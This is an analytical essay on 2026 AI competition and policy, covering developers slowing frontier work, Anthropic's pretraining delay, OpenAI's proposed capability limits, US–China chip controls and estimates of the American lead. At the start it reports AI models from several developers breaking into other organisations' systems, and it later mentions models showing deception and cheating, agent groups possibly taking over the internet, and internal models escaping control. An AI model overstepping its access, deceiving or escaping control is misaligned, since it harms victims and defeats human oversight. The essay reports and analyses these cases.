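- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.
- On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organisations. Its staff had found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs.
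- On 5 August, Meta's Muse model was the culprit in a breach at another company.
- On 18 September, Google said that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. It disclosed this after the Wall Street Journal made inquiries.

Four rival developers had the same kind of failure within a few months, so one company's carelessness cannot be the whole explanation. Competition may have left all four too little time to prepare. It is also possible that nobody yet knows how to contain such capable models, in which case a developer without rivals might have had the same accidents.

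In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company later said this came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorized behaviour. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

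OpenAI's pauses show that a developer will accept delay once its AI has visibly misbehaved. They provide less evidence about whether a developer will be cautious before an accident. Such caution matters more if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

### The staff letter and Amodei's September essay

Some employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that developers would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter had 1,224 signatures within a day, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it as companies.

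Amodei's position changed over the summer. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI models to aircraft and asked for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe releases. He thought stricter measures might become necessary later. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on developers to pace AI development, by which he means going more slowly than is technically possible, but without halting training.

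Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which had convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show deception and cheating that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By this argument, a slowdown becomes more valuable as AI gets closer to being dangerous, which is also when the winner's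 advantage is likely to look largest.

Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

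His rivals answered the same day. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

These endorsements committed the companies to little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk backed the whole plan, and that Musk named no policy. Altman made the only specific promise, to match Anthropic on evaluators. He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

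An agreement between rivals to delay products also carries legal risk, because it can look like a cartel. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman said publicly that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the campaign was an attempt to write rules in their own favour.

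### Anthropic slows down alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No particular incident caused the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

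*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes other restrictions the company announced in the same essay. The table shows what each restriction left unchanged.

| What Anthropic restricted | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale work on the model |
| General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Sales of existing models |
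| Use of a new frontier model in research on more capable AI | 14 days after training | Use of the model in safety, alignment and security research |

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the hold on releases either began later or did not cover them. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from making its models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. These transfers might slow Anthropic for longer than the delay, since capabilities work will still be short of people in January.

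Google continued to release models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Amodei's proposals, Google brought out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the day it released Gemini 4 Neon. Google says Neon ranks first on an index of AI systems that write code. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's progress to self-improvement.

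But Google released Neon 12 days before the essay appeared, so the release was not a response to it. Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, but Google had probably been working on Neon for months by then. The release shows that Google did not respond to a rival's slowdown by holding back a nearly finished product. A better test would be whether Google changed the date of its next big training run, but developers rarely publish such dates.

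Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, a six-week delay could use up half of that lead. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated, the delay would also forgo as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. Across METR's range of estimates, the equivalent is between 8 and 18 weeks.

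Anthropic should lose less than the full six weeks. According to the Russian magazine Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei added in a note that smaller-scale work would recover part of the lost time, but not most of it. Starting pretraining later may also delay the finished model by less than six weeks if better preparation prevents mistakes. Any loss of customers would appear only in 2027, when rivals may have newer models to sell.

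Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of the same day, which Tech Trenches points out would force some funds to buy them. Nobody can tell from one day's trading how investors valued the delay.

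The episode weakens Gao's claim that nobody will act alone, though he was writing about stopping and Anthropic only slowed down. It fits the theory that a developer can be somewhat cautious while it is ahead, since Anthropic was at or near the top of the rankings in November. Its February policy suggests that it might be less patient if it fell behind.

### A waiting period before AI builds its successor

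The 14-day rule is a small version of a law that Amodei wants, which would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes this speed limit among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and holding back models whose safeguards have not kept pace with their capabilities.

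Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A wait of fixed length slows development proportionally more as AI speeds up. The table shows how much longer each new generation would take if a developer needed a certain number of days to produce one and stopped all work on the next during the wait.

| Time per generation without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
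|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% longer | 50% longer |
| 60 days | 23% longer | 150% longer |
| 30 days | 47% longer | 300% longer |

Even if AI could design its successor in an afternoon, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 26. These figures show the most the rule could slow progress, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. The rule also doesn't limit how much each generation can improve on the last.

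In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a wait of 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, and he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, compared with about a year and a half for six waits of 90 days.

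Tech Trenches objects instead that nobody outside Anthropic is known to check whether it observes the 14-day period. The exemption for safety research makes checking harder, because the same experiment could count as alignment or capability research, and Anthropic decides which. An embedded evaluator could look at records of which projects used the new model, but only if Anthropic agreed to share them.

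Anthropic could have adopted the longer wait itself. Its choice of 14 days fits the view that competition limits what a company will do alone, since a 90-day wait might use up its whole lead while its rivals carried on. The choice also fits Amodei's description of the rule as an experiment, with a wait that may grow longer. The next few models should make it clearer which explanation is right.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

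OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think people could lose control of even an AI with the right goals if nobody understood what it was doing. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

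Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI has promised to publish its own progress on this measure, although the figures could help competitors.

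Perplexity would be a difficult basis for an agreement. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed the idea on 22 November, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from teaching a model to reason step by step. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code. A developer could therefore comply with a perplexity limit while making its model far more capable by other means.

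OpenAI did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. It wants developers to agree on the standards among themselves, whereas Amodei wants a law enforced by public agencies or licensed testers. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports OpenAI's argument that common standards would stop careful developers from losing ground to careless ones.

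The statement is most useful for describing the pressure OpenAI says it is under. The company complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A competitor in a trust dilemma would need to know this before holding back. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same, since saying it would not commit the company to anything, so the statement alone cannot establish which game the developers are playing.

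Amodei's position is less clear. He writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every developer in the world joined it. If Amodei would, the obstacle is a lack of trust, which better verification could remove. Otherwise, more trust might still produce a slowdown, but not a pause.

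### Why a company might slow down

Anthropic said it delayed because it wanted its next model to be safer, and this is the simplest explanation. The staff transfers support it, because experienced researchers are scarce and valuable. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

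Outsiders cannot rule out that the delay was ordinary and Anthropic later presented it as caution, because they never saw the original schedule and will not see when pretraining begins. The best evidence of a deliberate choice is the prospectus of 26 October, in which Anthropic told investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that the schedule changed.

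Part of the delay also served Anthropic's own interests. The company used the time to protect its weights from theft, which is a precaution against misuse but also helps keep a rival from catching up by stealing them. A purely self-interested developer might pay for the same security.

Fear of lawsuits could be another motive, though it does not fit Amodei's proposals very well. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, and a record of caution might help it persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. But Amodei wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI law. A company that mainly wanted protection from lawsuits would be more likely to ask that obeying those laws shield it from liability.

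The stock market listing is the critics' strongest evidence. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and advertised the delay in an essay eleven days later. The shares had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, below their offer price of $83, so the company had some reason to want good publicity. But they had recovered to about $92 by the last close before the essay. Before selling any shares, Anthropic had also told investors that the delay was a risk and that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. If it had mainly wanted to raise the offer price, it would more likely have promoted the delay before the sale.

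OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is evidence against this, since it meant giving up or at least postponing a large sum of money. But the company may still have had financial reasons to wait, and safety would have been the most flattering explanation to give.

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep competitors out. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams could cope with Amodei's law. The objection is fair about fixed costs, since a small developer trying to reach the frontier would pay for the same tests and evaluators with far less money.

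The waiting period, by contrast, would hold back the leader more than the companies behind it if it applied only to models that pushed the frontier forward. A company 90 days behind would have built an equal model by the time the leader was allowed to use its own for research, and could use it immediately. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would not choose such a rule unless it expected to lose the lead soon.

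These motives can all operate at once, and the events of one autumn are not enough to tell them apart. It would be easier to do so if evaluators inside Anthropic published the planned and actual dates of each training run, or if the company slowed down again while its shares were falling and it had nothing to sell.

### Does good practice spread by competition?

Amodei believes that competition can improve safety as well as erode it. In what he calls a race to the top, one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and the others copy it to attract staff, customers or good publicity. He says that when people join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

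Amodei admits that his theory of a race to the top has a drawback. Anthropic can do more to raise other developers' standards if it is ahead, but staying ahead also speeds up the field. He thinks the race to the top still works for a company that is not leading, but less powerfully.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and encouraging other companies to do both. He thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, so getting other companies to copy them would not make up for the extra speed. If a company can set an example from second place, it has less excuse for trying to come first. He likes the recruitment story but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what candidates value.

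The promise about evaluators is the clearest example of a practice spreading, but it also shows that competition can weaken a practice as it spreads. Anthropic made the promise on 12 September, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators. However, Mowshowitz finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. METR had a similar experience at Anthropic, which redacted much of the evidence behind METR's findings.

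Weaker standards can spread too. Within ten months of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic both made important precautions depend on what their rivals did. There is no proof that one copied the other, and each may have responded separately to the same pressure. But a company can cite a rival's example as easily to relax a rule as to tighten one.

Companies will probably find it easiest to copy practices that barely slow them down. Giving an evaluator office access and a laptop hardly delays a training run, whereas six weeks without pretraining could erase much of a company's lead. If Google or OpenAI now delayed a training run to match Anthropic, that would be much stronger evidence for Amodei's theory. If Anthropic instead shortened its next delay because Google had kept going, competition would have had the opposite effect.

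## How governments use the race in making policy

A law could hold every American developer to the same pace, which Anthropic could not do by slowing down on its own. Opponents of such a law argue that it would let China overtake the United States. Speeches, orders and votes show when governments use this argument and what they do next, but not what officials privately believe. Competition is a more convincing explanation for a policy when the government gives up something else it wants in order to compete, and a less convincing one when the policy also pleases people who wanted it for other reasons.

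### The American AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with the claim that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It recommends repealing federal rules that hinder AI, reviewing consumer-protection investigations begun under President Biden, and limiting AI funding for states whose AI laws might make that funding less effective.

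Some of the plan follows from a race with China, such as faster permits for data centres, tighter enforcement of chip controls and better intelligence on foreign AI projects. Other parts have little to do with the race, such as removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk, and having the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "ideological bias". Vice President JD Vance, whom the plan quotes, also argued that heavy regulation would unfairly benefit established companies, which would be a reason to avoid it even if China had no AI industry.

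The order of events also suggests that the race was partly a justification for a decision already made. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, so the release can hardly have caused the decision. His adviser David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right.

The plan calls for government evaluation of national security risks and for investment in AI control and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). These measures could make AI safer without requiring any developer to wait.

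### Overriding state laws

In 2025 House Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). MeriTalk's *Obernolte* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who supported the measure, later called it a "messaging amendment" and said he had not expected it to get through committee. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Nathan Leamer, who runs an industry-backed campaign group, warns that a patchwork of state laws would hand leadership to China.

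Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says American leadership in AI will promote "dominance across many domains". A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives a different emphasis, saying the order protects innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

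A single strict national law would end the inconsistency, but it would not help developers move faster if its tests took months. A Utah bill offers some evidence of whether inconsistency or delay mattered more to the administration. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, with the heaviest duties falling on companies earning at least $500 million a year. In February 2026 a White House office called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). There was no national law for it to conflict with, and compliance costs would have been small for companies that large. But the White House may have objected to any state regulating AI development, whatever the bill required.

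Industry had its own reasons to support overriding state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that doing so would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. None of this benefit requires beating China, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

The race argument has therefore helped promote a policy that companies already wanted, but it hasn't been enough to get it through Congress. In July 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would impose federal duties on developers and bar states from adding their own on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

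### Denying chips, then selling them

Chip controls are better evidence that competition can lead governments to adopt a policy, because they cost American companies sales. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Some officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. Axios reporters later wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China".

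The Trump administration used the race to defend the opposite policy. Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and by that definition selling chips abroad could be a way to win. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called export controls "misguided". Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change in policy partly to American technology companies that could no longer profit from the controls and wanted foreign markets.

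The two policies rest on different ideas of what winning the race means. If the goal is to build AGI first and AGI is near, every chip that reaches China could help it get there before America. But Chinese developers who use American chips are customers if the goal is a large share of the world market. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". People who agree that America must win can therefore disagree about what the government should do with American chips.

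In November 2026 the administration moved back towards denying China access to advanced computing power. A new rule requires some overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of it to Chinese companies. Some operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get one, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Congress may go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scandal at Nvidia led members of both parties to seek stricter controls.

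### Europe's delay and voluntary rules in Washington

The European Union has postponed its AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. It also wanted to make European companies more competitive, a year after former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned in a report that Europe was falling behind the United States and China.

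The postponed duties have little bearing on a race to superintelligence. Separate obligations for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, had already begun to apply in August 2025, and a government trying to win that race would have delayed those first. The postponement is more consistent with a broader worry about growth and paperwork.

The White House accord on AI of September 2026 is voluntary. That month Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), citing Reuters. A voluntary accord is consistent with his argument, but a government that disliked regulating business would also have chosen one, so the choice is weak evidence that the race influenced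 policy.

Fear of what AI can do has also pushed the administration towards stricter control. After Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, officials considered requiring government clearance before developers could release certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, compared the idea to drug approval, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The Internet Governance Project (2026) points out that describing AI development as a race can support licensing as well as deregulation, because it presents a commercial technology as a matter of national security.

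### How companies promoted the race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument through years of lobbying. Its writer also co-authored research on the subject with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026). Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that California's proposed AI safety law would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute found the same argument in campaigns against a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust reforms.

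OpenAI has used the argument since at least 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it to support every proposal. One proposal was looser copyright rules for training data, which a company that trains on copyrighted work would want even if it had no foreign rivals.

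This history shows that companies find the race argument useful, but it is weaker evidence that they changed government decisions. Anthropic and Nvidia both cite the race, Anthropic to ask for tighter chip controls and Nvidia to ask for looser ones, so industry pressure alone cannot explain which policy a government adopts. Some people who shaped Biden's controls came from research groups worried about catastrophic risk. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two of those groups, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND.

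In a paper quoted by *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely "a fiction" and says the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Whether he is right depends on what China is trying to do.

### What China says and does

China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and help the country cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which transformed economies as they spread.

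Spending and organisation in China also suggest that the government is not running a crash programme to build AGI. It has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as such a programme would probably require, and The Wire China found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-style programme. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer also called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion when the publication Transformer compared it with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone.

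But some Chinese developers do want to reach the frontier. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. In June 2026 Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie predicted that China would have a model to match Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to distillation by Chinese developers.

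The Chinese government has also begun to treat AI as something to keep from others. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed 40 additions to China's list of controlled technology exports, mostly aimed at AI, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal would ban 14 of these exports outright and require a licence for the other 26. These rules count against the idea that Beijing sees AI as an ordinary technology to be shared widely. But China already controls exports of rare-earth processing technology in the same way, so the new rules are not evidence of a project to build superintelligence.

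American policy may influence China's AI policy. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Beijing favours growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens political control when it feels strong. After the success of ChatGPT in 2022, for example, Beijing gave Chinese companies more regulatory freedom to catch up. If this pattern holds, a wider American lead could lead China to relax its own rules. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of an AI race takes hold.

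The race narrative already makes caution harder to defend in China. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said the opening line of the American plan had undercut people in China who argue for safety rules. Chinese commentators also distrust American talk of restraint. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the state-run Global Times that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to.

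### The September summit and the incident channel

In late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. The White House did not say in its announcement when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

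Governments can only warn each other about AI incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the US and China would each first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Google took four months to disclose that Gemini had broken into three companies. If one of them had been Chinese, the Chinese government might have discovered the attack long before the US government could explain that it was an accident.

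The US and Chinese governments have kept talking. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were setting up an AI dialogue and that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to draft an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The American rule on overseas computing power also took effect on 19 November.

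The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war, but neither it nor the dialogue limits how fast either country develops AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

### How much of the lead would a slowdown cost?

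If the United States slowed its developers and China kept its current speed, China would eventually overtake it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that China would probably slow down too, because its developers learn so much from American models. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. It calls this advantage drafting, after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind a leader. Drafting includes distillation, theft, reading published research and buying training data after the price has fallen.

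The first estimate comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that compares the release dates of models with similar abilities and finds an average gap of seven months. The second builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP calculates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that should give them a 13-month lead. IFP attributes the 6.5-month shortfall to distillation, drawing on limited evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

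Release dates probably understate the lead, since American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk would add two months for this, which makes the gap about nine months with drafting and more than 15 without.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much limiting computing power would shorten the American lead. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds a little over three months. Halving the computing power that American developers use for research would then shorten their lead by about three months, and cutting it to a quarter would shorten it by more than six. This estimate assumes that Chinese developers gain nothing extra from the slowdown and that past trends continue while AI takes over more of the research.

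### A six-month release delay

Holding back finished models has a different effect from building them more slowly. Suppose China is seven months behind, and American developers start keeping each new model private for an extra six months while continuing to build better ones. If this delays Chinese developers by a fraction d of those six months, the gap between the two countries' best models becomes 7 + 6d months, and the gap between their released models becomes 1 + 6d months.

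| How far Chinese progress depends on released American models | Gap between best models | Gap between released models |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (d = 0) | 7 months | 1 month |
| Half (d = 0.5) | 10 months | 4 months |
| Completely (d = 1) | 13 months | 7 months |

If there is no dependence, China appears to have almost caught up, although the real lead hasn't changed. If dependence is complete, the real lead nearly doubles, but customers see the same gap as before.

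If American developers instead stopped building for six months, their best models would still be between one and seven months ahead of the best Chinese models (last column). A halt of several years would be riskier, because Chinese developers would run out of things to learn from old American models and make progress on their own.

Recent events suggest that Chinese developers depend partly on distilling American models. Zhipu missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It instead released a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones. Another developer, Moonshot, attributes the gains of its Kimi K3 model to a new design and denies that they came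 from distillation.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data because of its safeguards. But when Claude writes software, users can still see the files it edits and the tests it runs, and a rival can train on those. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

A release delay also leaves the most capable models running inside the companies that built them, where they could still speed up research or escape control. It does nothing to stop a rival from stealing an unreleased model.

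### The lead in computing power

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can do both because its main advantage is computing power. He estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Since extra computing power speeds up research less than proportionally, he thinks the American developer would do research about 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one if their models were equally capable.

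Speed therefore rises roughly with the square root of computing power, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. On that rule, the American developer could match its rival's speed with 29% of its own computing power. If it used 57%, it would be using twice as much as its rival and moving about 1.4 times as fast, with the other 43% left for safety, security and customers.

Parrack adds that a country with more computing power can run more AI even if its models are no better. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar argument, comparing AI systems to virtual employees whose number depends on the available chips.

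The argument assumes that having more AI systems can make up for having less capable ones. Nine times as many systems would be a great advantage in writing software or defending networks, but perhaps not against a rival with a much more capable model. Parrack also assumes that pacing would make AI safer. He argues in part that rushing causes delays too, since accidents and forced pauses have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

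His 3.5-fold figure is also a problem for ChinaTalk's argument. At a little over three months per doubling, a 3.5-fold advantage would by itself produce a lead of about six months, close to the gap Epoch observes. Drafting would then explain little of the gap, and a slowdown would give up more of the lead. IFP's figure of 16 leads to the opposite conclusion. Which conclusion is right depends on whether progress comes from a country's developers as a group or from its best-equipped one.

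The advantage could also shrink. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train models on Chinese chips, and Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether those chips can sustain long training runs. The Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes the belief in Washington that the United States can lock in its lead. But Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

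### Why no lead feels large enough

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, doubts that better estimates will settle the matter. People in Washington told her the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with pacing, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was enough. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", which also sets no threshold.

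Qian argues that the fear of falling behind persists because people keep changing the measure. If American models are better, they point to China's engineers, electricity or data, or to its success in putting AI to use. She considers these advantages exaggerated or irrelevant. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but lacks the advanced chips to use more of it for AI. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025.

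Wanting a larger lead can be rational, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it lets the leader take more precautions. But the leader benefits only if it uses some of its lead to take them, and a government that always wants a larger lead never will. Officials could answer Qian by saying in advance how many months of lead they would give up for which safety measures. If they reached that lead and then raised the target without new evidence about China, they would confirm her suspicion.

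### The security case for racing

The strongest security argument for staying ahead of China is that Chinese developers could reach very powerful AI while pursuing commercial success, and the government could then use it for repression, cyberattacks or war. This argument holds even if China is not seeking superintelligence. Anthropic argues in a post about 2028 that if the United States protects its advantage in computing power, democracies will set the rules for AI and have their best chance of working with China on safety. It expects that chance to be smaller if Chinese developers catch up.

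The effects of delay could also be hard to reverse. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, argues that a lead in computing power reinforces itself, because a country with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods. By the same logic, a country that gave up its lead might struggle to regain it. People who think the race will end soon have more reason to worry about losing a few months.

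But a large lead doesn't guarantee cooperation. As the lead grows, a rival has less reason to trust the leader's promises and may have more reason to attack.

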